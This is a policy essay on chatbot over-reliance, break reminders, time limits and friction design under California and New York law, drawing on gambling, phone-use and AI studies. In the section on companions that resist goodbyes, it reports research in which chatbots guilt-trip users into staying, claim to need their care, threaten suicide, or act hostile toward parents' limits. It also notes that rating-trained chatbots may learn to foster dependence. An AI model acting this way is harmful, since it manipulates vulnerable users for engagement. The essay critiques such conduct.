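Adam's Law repeals SB 243's three-hour break reminder and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start six months later (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). If the repeal applies from January, then until July neither law will require companies to remind Californian minors to take a break.

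### Whom the triggers miss

Someone who opens ChatGPT eight times a day for ten minutes will never see a reminder that appears only after three hours of continuing use, even if they can't make a decision without it. Among the young adults surveyed earlier, frequent use was a better sign of feeling dependent than long sessions were.

Companies have less reason to discourage frequent visits. OpenAI writes that it does not measure success by time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but a person who returns every day because they can no longer write an email alone would count as a success by the same measure.

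The laws also cover chatbots unevenly. California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, which Eichen and Leong think probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. It excludes bots used only for certain purposes, such as customer service and technical assistance. ChatGPT might therefore be covered even when someone uses it only to break chores into steps, while an app that does only that might not be.

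Adam's Law addresses frequent short visits better because its two-hour limit applies to total use across the day. But it restricts some teenagers much more than others, because only a parent with an account linked to the child's can change the limits. A 17-year-old with ADHD who wanted to use a chatbot to plan homework all evening would need a parent to adjust the settings, which isn't an option if the parents are absent or the teenager doesn't want them to know about the chatbot.

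The section that sets these limits makes no exception for a teenager who is upset when the time runs out. Companies must separately refer children to crisis services and, if there is an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line. A teenager who is overwhelmed but not suicidal could still lose access in the middle of a conversation.

Adults could face the limits too. A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone and can lift the default limits only for people it actually knows to be adults. An adult who relies on such a chatbot to get through the day might have to prove their age or stop after two hours.

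### Will anyone find out whether they help?

SB 243 requires annual reports from July 2027, but companies only have to report how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts. They do not have to report how many break reminders they showed or what users did next, so the reports may not show whether a reminder ever ended a conversation.

Adam's Law requires more. By 1 January 2029, companies must have an outside auditor examine existing chatbots. The audit must describe the protections a company adopted against harm to children and document how the company tested whether they work. The public will see only a high-level summary. By January 2028, companies must also start testing whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Those tests would not show whether a feature such as a time limit helps children.

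A company could get a better answer much sooner by randomly withholding the break reminder from some users, then comparing how soon each group stopped, whether they came back later that night, and how they felt the next day. Return visits matter because a reminder that splits one three-hour conversation into two shorter ones would look effective if the company counted only session length.

### What happened when gamblers had to pause

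Pop-up messages on online gambling sites closely resemble break reminders in chatbots. In *Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?* (2014), Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths studied a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine site. It told players how many games they had played and asked whether they wanted to continue. About 1% of the sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there, roughly nine times as many as before the site introduced the pop-up.

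Even with the ninefold increase, around 99 in 100 sessions carried on. People who play 1,000 games in a row may be unusually determined, and the same is probably true of people who chat for three hours. A reminder at that point reaches the people least likely to act on it. Still, the pop-up cost almost nothing and stopped a few people who would otherwise have kept losing money, so a tiny effect could be worth having. That argument is weaker for chatbot reminders, because another ten minutes of conversation may do no harm.

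A compulsory break is a stronger measure than a reminder, but it can make people want the activity more. In *Breaks in Play: Do They Achieve Intended Aims?* (2016), Blaszczynski and colleagues had university students play simulated blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Craving was stronger with the longer break. The researchers suggested that people feel driven to finish something they have started, so an interruption with nothing else to do can maintain or strengthen the urge.

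The participants were students playing a laboratory game, so the result may not hold for regular gamblers, let alone people talking to a chatbot. But the explanation would apply to someone who is halfway through describing why they are upset or has received three steps of a seven-step plan. Being cut off could make them more eager to return. Someone seeking reassurance about a headache might spend a forced break thinking about the headache. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the chatbot finish its answer before the break and suggesting something to do during it.

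The phone studies are more encouraging, since reminders in the Wellspent app reduced use. But Wellspent's users had chosen their own limits, while ChatGPT's reminder and the legally required notices reach people who never asked for them and are more likely to resent them or dismiss them unread.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a break from chatbots can help, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

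Both groups answered surveys before and during the two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which is a small effect. If the groups had started out equally lonely, the typical person in the two-week group would have ended up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey, so the apparent increase may mean little.

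People in the two-week group also reported more social support and more interactions in person. Their time spent socialising did not rise significantly more overall, but the gap between the groups widened over time. Some of the change came from people asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would otherwise have used ChatGPT. However, only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life.

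The break did not significantly change people's emotional state or broader wellbeing. It also did not significantly change how long they worked, so they seem to have managed without AI, at least for a fortnight, though nobody measured how well they did the work.

Two weeks later, people who had taken the long break felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. These results are the most relevant to over-reliance, because some people who depend on chatbots describe a loss of confidence. But neither difference was significant when the break ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take time to develop. The differences could also be due to chance, since the study measured many outcomes, although the researchers adjusted for multiple tests.

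The break may not have changed habits much. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the other group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down.

#### What a paid break can tell us about a pop-up

Participants could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI for two weeks, or $5.71 for staying off it for a day. About 19% of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey had broken the rule, despite the money and the software. A pop-up that offers no money and has a "Keep chatting" button is a far weaker intervention, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that break reminders reduce loneliness.

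Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Someone paid to give up AI for two weeks might expect to feel more connected, and answer accordingly. But expectations probably don't explain the whole result, because emotional state did not improve. More people dropped out of the one-day group before the final survey (26%, against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

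Selection is a bigger problem when applying the findings to people in distress. Everyone in the study had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. A person who needs ChatGPT to start the day, or who talks to it to stop a panic attack, would be more likely to refuse. Most participants (84%) used AI most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people lose a chatbot they use for comfort.

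People who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from the break, but people who had used ChatGPT for longer, measured by account age, did. This counts against triggers based on hours of use. One explanation is that longer-term users relied on ChatGPT in more of their routines. A reminder after three hours would miss someone who has gradually stopped asking other people for help over two years.

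Zhao and colleagues want assistants that encourage contact with other people. They do not recommend giving up AI, because people would lose its benefits. If the small requests are what matter, a chatbot could answer the question about dinner and mention that a relative might have a good recipe. This would probably do more for loneliness than suggesting a break, which can be spent alone. It would suit someone who has simply fallen out of the habit of asking, but it could be another unhelpful referral for an autistic person who finds such requests exhausting, or for someone with no relative to ask.

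### Is it kind to keep saying that a chatbot isn't human?

Lawmakers who require AI disclosure notices seem to assume that people will rely less on a chatbot if they remember it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026). They point out that people who seek out companion chatbots generally know the chatbots aren't human and become attached anyway. Isolated people may feel even more alone when reminded that their only source of support is a machine.

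They also argue that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't gossip or think less of them. If so, a notice might encourage people to share more. This fits the experience of the autistic users who found ChatGPT easier to talk to than friends. A notice every three hours that it is not a person would remind them of what they like about it.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one user felt sad to be venting to an AI, which lends some support to the worry about isolation. But that user was not reacting to a legal notice, and a sad thought is different from lasting harm. The risk that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo identified is plausible, but finding out how large it is would require a trial with isolated users.

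The main reply to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo is that chatbots should be honest about being AI whether or not this reduces use. People are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, because the answer affects what they disclose, how much they trust the sympathy they receive and whether they think they owe anything in return. A company should not be allowed to hide the truth from someone because it would upset them. Some users, particularly children and people whose chatbot has told them that it has feelings, may also be less certain that they are talking to an AI than Laestadius and Campos-Castillo assume.

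This is a convincing argument for a notice at the start, when the person has not yet confided anything and can decide whether to go on. It also supports answering truthfully whenever someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI. It is a much weaker argument for a notice every three hours, because someone who read and understood the first notice has not been deceived since. Supporters of repeated notices need a different argument, for instance that people in long conversations start to forget they are talking to an AI. That is a psychological claim and, unlike the claim about honesty, it needs evidence.

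The EU's rule follows this reasoning fairly closely, since it requires disclosure once. New York's also requires a repeat notice at least every three hours, for adults as well as children. That notice could appear just after someone has written that nobody would miss them. Companies can show it earlier and choose the wording, as long as it says the user is not communicating with a human. A company could therefore add that the person can keep talking, or show the notice at a natural pause, but it could not skip the notice because the timing was bad.

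Repeated notices make more sense when a chatbot keeps implying that it is human, but it would be better to change what the chatbot writes. A second New York law does this for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features, including any suggestion that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The ban also covers flattery and messages that encourage secrecy.

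Such rules are harder to apply than a three-hour timer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy non-profit, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear where normal responsiveness ends. For example, "I'm sorry you had such a horrible day" is a polite reply to a 15-year-old, but it also implies that the chatbot has an emotion. A cautious company might make its chatbot less warm with all teenagers, and users have reacted badly to that kind of change before.

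### Companions that resist goodbyes

Break reminders rely on users being able to simply leave, which some companion chatbots make difficult. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users into continuing conversations and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when a user suggested ending the relationship.

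Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship for the company's benefit. They recruited partly by contacting people who had written publicly about their experiences, which people with dramatic stories are more likely to do. Sixteen interviews can show that such behaviour exists and how it feels, but not how often it happens.

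A larger study suggests that milder forms are common. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to chatbots on popular companion apps. More than a third of the chatbots' replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, partly by making them curious or angry. A company that counts messages would record extra engagement from someone who stayed to argue, even though that person had not enjoyed the conversation more.

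This behaviour can cancel out a reminder. Suppose a pop-up suggests a break and a lonely user types that they are going to bed. If the companion replies that it will be sad without them, the user has to overcome guilt as well as habit. The plea is also personal and arrives in the conversation itself, unlike the generic pop-up. People who use a chatbot for comfort late at night may be least able to resist it.

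A chatbot can also undermine limits that other people set. An analysis of SB 243 for the California Legislature cites a reported case in which an autistic teenager's chatbot responded with hostility to his parents' limits on his use.

From July 2027, Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, suggesting that they need to return often, or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The first two restrictions are easy to defend. The third could harm distressed teenagers if companies read it as a reason to turn them away, although the law doesn't forbid chatbots from offering comfort. SB 243 has no equivalent protection for adults, and the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed were all adults during their relationships.

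Preventing a chatbot from pleading with users to stay removes friction, since obstacles to leaving are a form of sludge. It doesn't make the chatbot harder to reach for someone who needs quick help. This is a clear advantage over a timer, which interrupts everyone.

### Moving to another chatbot

Users can get around a time limit by switching to another company's chatbot. The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so the law allows a teenager who reaches it on one company's app to spend another two hours on a different company's. The law requires each company to check users' ages, but it does not require companies to share how long someone has been chatting.

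Zhao and colleagues had to block 36 services to keep people off AI, which shows how many substitutes there are. Moving to another app takes only a few minutes. People can also run a chatbot on their own computer, where no company can show a notice or enforce a limit, though few will go as far as the Reddit user who built their own version of a companion platform.

Stronger limits give people more reason to switch to another service. Hardly anyone is likely to abandon ChatGPT because of an occasional pop-up. In November 2025, by contrast, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, after first limiting them to two hours a day. Some of those teenagers probably chatted less, and others probably found a substitute. Character.AI could tell from its own records only that they had left, so a company can think a limit has reduced chatbot use when its users have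 gone elsewhere.

Switching to another chatbot could also make a person less safe. A large company that operates in California needs a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it has reason to worry about lawsuits and regulators. A small app based abroad may lack both. Someone who leaves the first chatbot because of a time limit also loses its crisis referrals. They may also lose the saved instructions and past conversations that made it useful, which matters particularly to people who use it to plan.

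Lawmakers need not give up on limits, because many teenagers will accept a default rather than go to the trouble of changing apps. Restrictions on manipulation are less likely to drive people away than restrictions on access, since few users would leave an app because it let them say goodnight without pressing them to stay. Each company can see only what users do on its own app, so researchers would have to follow the same users across different apps to find out how many leave because of time limits.

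## Who should control the friction, and can it be aimed at the right moments?

A user might turn on a ten-second wait before a chatbot's replies, a company or a law might apply it to everyone, or software might add it after flagging a conversation as a sign of over-reliance. Whoever controls the wait largely decides who gets it and whether they can skip it when they need to.

### Friction people set for themselves

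Users know things about their own needs that a company can't easily find out. Someone revising for an exam may want a chatbot to question them about the material but just tell them the bus times. People also tend to resent an obstacle less if they chose it. Some participants in Chen and Gero's study asked to be able to turn friction on and off by task. One found Socratic questions useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing.

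A switch that people can flip at any moment does little against a strong habit. A commitment device, which is a limit people set in advance because they don't trust themselves to resist temptation later, is harder to escape. For example, someone might install a browser extension that locks them out of Facebook after 30 minutes a day. Earlier research cited in *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2023) found that self-control tools generally reduce screen time more when they enforce limits more strictly. Apple's Screen Time limits are easy to ignore, and the app one sec is also fairly mild, since it lets users continue after a few seconds.

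In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested a commitment device for social media in a randomised experiment, letting some participants set a daily limit for each app on their phone. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) reports that the experiment had 1,933 participants in total and that those with limits usually couldn't override them immediately. The limits cut social media use by about 22 minutes a day, Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports, and people were willing to pay for them. Participants who received limits or payments to cut down also said they were less likely to use their phones to procrastinate or to distract themselves from anxiety. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to chatbots, because the participants were giving up a distraction, whereas a chatbot may be helping someone with the task or the anxiety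 itself.

Many people who sign up for commitment devices don't follow through. In *Appointments* (2021), a trial that tried to get men tested for HIV, 51% of the men wanted a commitment device, but only 41% of those who signed up for one went to a clinic. Offering an ordinary appointment worked about twice as well. Appointments might also suit people who struggle to start tasks. For example, a chatbot could offer to begin a tax return with them at ten o'clock, without locking them out of anything.

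People also weaken their own rules. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) analysed the records of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, software that helps people spend less time online. Users typically began with hard obstacles and slipped into easier ones, expecting to return to the hard ones soon. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018) found that HabitLab worked better when it varied the obstacles, but more people uninstalled it (*Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*). Explaining the changes as they happened halved the rate at which people left.

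A commitment device assumes that people judge better when they set it than when it takes effect. This is plausible for Instagram at midnight, because nothing important has changed since the morning, but much less plausible for distress. Someone who sets a one-hour limit on a calm Sunday doesn't know that they will have a panic attack on Thursday. Limiting only one kind of use would be safer. A student who keeps asking about a headache could tell the chatbot in advance to reassure them about it only twice, and leave all other uses unrestricted. But choosing such settings takes planning, so people who need executive support may never do it unless the chatbot offers them a simple choice.

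### Friction for everyone

People who don't recognise a problem won't choose protection from it, and Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. A company that makes friction optional can also hide the setting in a menu. Imposed friction reaches people who would never look for it, and nobody has to read their conversations to decide who needs it. The Danish teenagers who tried the app one sec hadn't sought it out, yet those who had to wait or plan cut their social media use by about a third.

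People differ too much for a single rule to suit everyone. Brookings' *Digital addiction* reports that in the social media experiment, self-control problems accounted for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, but less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%. A limit strict enough to help the second group would mostly be a nuisance to the first.

As a compromise, Brookings suggests that lawmakers require companies to build in tools for setting limits and to prompt users about them regularly. The prompts would reach people who never open their settings, but users would still decide whether to set a limit, and those who declined would face no delay. Regulators would have to watch how companies presented the offer, since gamblers set higher deposit limits when the menu included very high figures. For adults, requiring these prompts seems better than making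 everyone wait, at least until someone shows that such a wait helps chatbot users.

### Can software tell who is over-relying?

If friction appeared only when a user showed signs of over-reliance, it could leave most conversations unchanged and be tailored to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues propose several levels of friction. If someone repeatedly lets a chatbot judge their feelings, it could ask for their own view first or offer several possibilities rather than one. If someone starts to treat the chatbot as their only support, it could encourage them to consider other sources of support. This approach requires distinguishing these patterns from ordinary use.

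Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open AI models could recognise their 14 behaviours in messages to companion chatbots. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. For 12 behaviours, at least one set-up reached 0.70, which they considered satisfactory. The best scores were 0.93 for deferring to the AI about one's feelings and 0.78 for depending on it emotionally. These scores are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of many set-ups for each behaviour using the same examples they scored them on.

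The models missed every example of the other two behaviours, expressing no need to talk to other people and compulsively returning to the chatbot. There were only six such examples, so the test is weak evidence about whether better detectors could find them. But both behaviours are among the clearest signs of over-reliance, and a detector that misses them could miss the people who most need help.

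Mouse and keyboard activity can also give clues to over-reliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people as they ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. People who accepted more of the errors tended to paste long passages without editing them, while those who accepted fewer often read the task carefully first and revised what they pasted. In the ranking task, only people who over-relied heavily paused for a long time on the task page and then typed and deleted text in the chatbot window.

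Someone with task paralysis might show exactly these signs. They could stare at the task, make several false starts at a message, and then paste the chatbot's whole plan because they have no energy left to edit it. A detector based on these signs would penalise them for the difficulty that brought them to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation and lack of expertise can produce similar behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a predictive model.

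The largest test used 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each relevant conversation for signs that the chatbot could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They also rated dependence as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That standard is loose for deciding when to interrupt someone, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

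Their description of severe dependence covers a person who can't function without AI, and gives the example "I can't get through my day without you". That could describe someone in serious trouble, or a disabled person who has found a tool that works. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is harder to detect in areas such as life choices, which have no clear standard for a correct answer. A conversation may show that someone relies heavily on a chatbot, but often not whether they would be better off relying on it less.

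### Why most alerts could be mistakes

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly interrupt the wrong people if over-reliance is rare. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 sessions show over-reliance, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It interrupts 57,500 sessions, 8,000 correctly and 49,500 (86%) by mistake. The table shows how this changes with the base rate, which is the share of sessions that show over-reliance.

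| Base rate | Correct interruptions | Mistaken interruptions | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.15%** | 1,200 | 49,925 | 98% |
| **1%** | 8,000 | 49,500 | 86% |
| **8%** | 64,000 | 46,000 | 42% |
| **20%** | 160,000 | 40,000 | 20% |

The imaginary detector would pass Nguyen and colleagues' test, which used one example of each behaviour for every four other messages, a base rate of 20%. On that mix, its F1 score would be 0.80, above their standard of 0.70. But in sessions where only 1% of people over-rely, six out of seven of its flags would be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their scores don't show how precise the detectors would be in real use.

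Nobody knows the base rate, partly because it depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is a share of users, not sessions, but it suggests how low the rate could be under a strict definition. By contrast, about a quarter of the young adults Milton and colleagues surveyed felt dependent on chatbots.

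The rate also varies with the topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Distortion isn't the same as over-reliance, but if over-reliance followed a similar pattern, a company could halve the share of alerts that are mistaken by checking only personal conversations. But these are also the conversations people most want to keep private, and the ones where a mistaken interruption could hurt most.

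Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more real cases. At a base rate of 1%, 83% of interruptions would still be mistakes even if the detector caught every case. For half of its interruptions to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of ordinary sessions, instead of 5%.

Waiting for a pattern to recur could help. Suppose 1% of users over-rely, and a detector interrupts people only after flagging them in two separate sessions. If its errors were independent, only 28% of the people it interrupted would not be over-relying. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because someone who pastes in whole plans every day because they have ADHD would trigger the same false alarm each time.

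The harm from a false alarm depends on the intervention it triggers. Suggesting that someone call a friend does little harm, while a lockout could leave them without help. Nguyen and colleagues argue that stronger interventions need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify the most serious ones.

False alarms are a weak argument for imposing friction on everyone instead. At a base rate of 1%, a universal wait would needlessly delay 990,000 sessions, 20 times as many as the detector would. However, a mistaken alert, unlike a universal wait, might suggest to people that something is wrong with them, especially if they already feel ashamed of needing help.

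### The privacy cost

A company can notice a pattern that develops over weeks only if it keeps some record of emotional conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, particularly if the company stores the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. A company could use a list of people who find it hard to stay away from a chatbot to sell to them as well as to protect them.

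OpenAI already keeps a limited record of this kind. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that help ChatGPT recognise a developing risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. Tracking over-reliance in the same way would mean keeping notes on many more people, often about behaviour as ordinary as asking for advice.

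Notifying someone else has even higher stakes. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes notifications to a person the user has chosen and safety notifications to parents. Such a message could save a life in a suicidal crisis. But many people confide in chatbots because they don't want to burden their families. A notification that they seem to rely on ChatGPT for comfort would reveal what they had kept private, and some would stop confiding in anyone.

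Companies could count visits instead of reading conversations. In Milton and colleagues' survey, frequent and growing use was a better sign of feeling dependent than long sessions were. A person's own device could keep the count and show it only to them. But ten requests for reassurance would produce the same count as ten steps of a cleaning plan.

### Four ways to reduce the harm

**Friction could come after help.** The person at the swimming pool would get an immediate answer, and any question or suggestion would follow. No trial seems to have compared friction before and after a chatbot's first reply. Putting friction later makes help easier to reach, but it may protect people's judgement less well. Chen and Gero cite a study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model could anchor people on particular information and positions. People who started without the model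 could think more critically if they had enough time. So friction could reasonably come first when someone wants to practise forming an opinion, but not when they want to calm down. When the risk is a mistaken action, such as sending an angry email, the friction can go between the chatbot's draft and the send button.

**People who need help urgently should be able to skip the friction.** Asking them to explain why would recreate the obstacle, so the bypass should be a single button that always works. However, people may start pressing it automatically, as they do with security warnings. Some participants in the social media experiment could postpone a limit, but usually only after a delay, which would defeat the purpose for someone in a panic. A chatbot could instead let people through immediately and later show them how often they had used the button. Researchers have not yet tested whether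 this would keep the friction useful.

**Help could fade at the user's pace.** Gradually reducing help is still unproven in chatbots that support executive function. HabitLab's records suggest that if the pace is left entirely to users, they may keep choosing the easy option while planning to do more next week. That matters for a student who wants to learn to plan, but much less for someone with a permanent difficulty.

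**Chatbots could show people their own use.** Chen and Gero built a prototype called Usage Mirror that helps people monitor themselves, but it wasn't one of the six designs they tested. Phone studies are only modestly encouraging, since greyscale screens and time limits both reduced screen time more than monitoring did. Still, Zhu and colleagues found some users who had deliberately stopped using AI after recognising that it was harming their mental health or daily functioning. They also quote someone who had exchanged "almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot". A useful summary would describe what the messages were for. "You asked about your headache on 19 days this month" gives a person more to think about than total hours, although for someone with health anxiety it could become another thing to check.

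### What companies stand to gain

The companies that would add friction also earn money from chatbot use. If a company sells advertising or charges by the message, it loses income whenever friction reduces use. If it charges a flat monthly fee, it saves money by limiting heavy users, who cost more to serve, but it also benefits from dependence, because people who feel they can't manage without a chatbot are the least likely to cancel.

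OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show heavy use harmed them, since struggling people may turn to it more often. Either way, a company that wanted to protect these users would have to risk losing some of its most frequent customers.

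User ratings may not push companies towards better designs. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Companies have often used such ratings to train chatbots, so a chatbot trained to please people may also learn to encourage their dependence. In Milton and colleagues' survey, participants who felt dependent said that a chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings somewhat increased their use. This was the only one of 15 design features that clearly separated them from other users.

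Companies can also present a commercial limit as a way to protect users. Suppose a free chatbot stops after 20 messages and suggests a break, but lets anyone who pays $20 a month continue. The limit may be a fair way to ration expensive computing, but it isn't a safeguard. It does nothing for people who rely on the chatbot so heavily that they will pay, and it cuts off people who can't afford to, perhaps while they are explaining why they are upset. A limit meant to protect people would apply to subscribers too, let the conversation reach a sensible stopping point, and leave a way to get urgent help.

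Triggered friction gives companies a less visible way to favour themselves, because someone has to decide how much evidence justifies an interruption. A company could set that threshold so high that its detector almost never interrupted a paying customer, and still advertise the detector as a protection. Nguyen and colleagues want users and relevant experts to have a say in setting it. Companies could also put a "this was a mistake" button on every interruption and publish how often people press it. The button wouldn't show whether an interruption was justified, since people who over-rely may not think they do, but outsiders could at least see how often the friction appears and whom it annoys.
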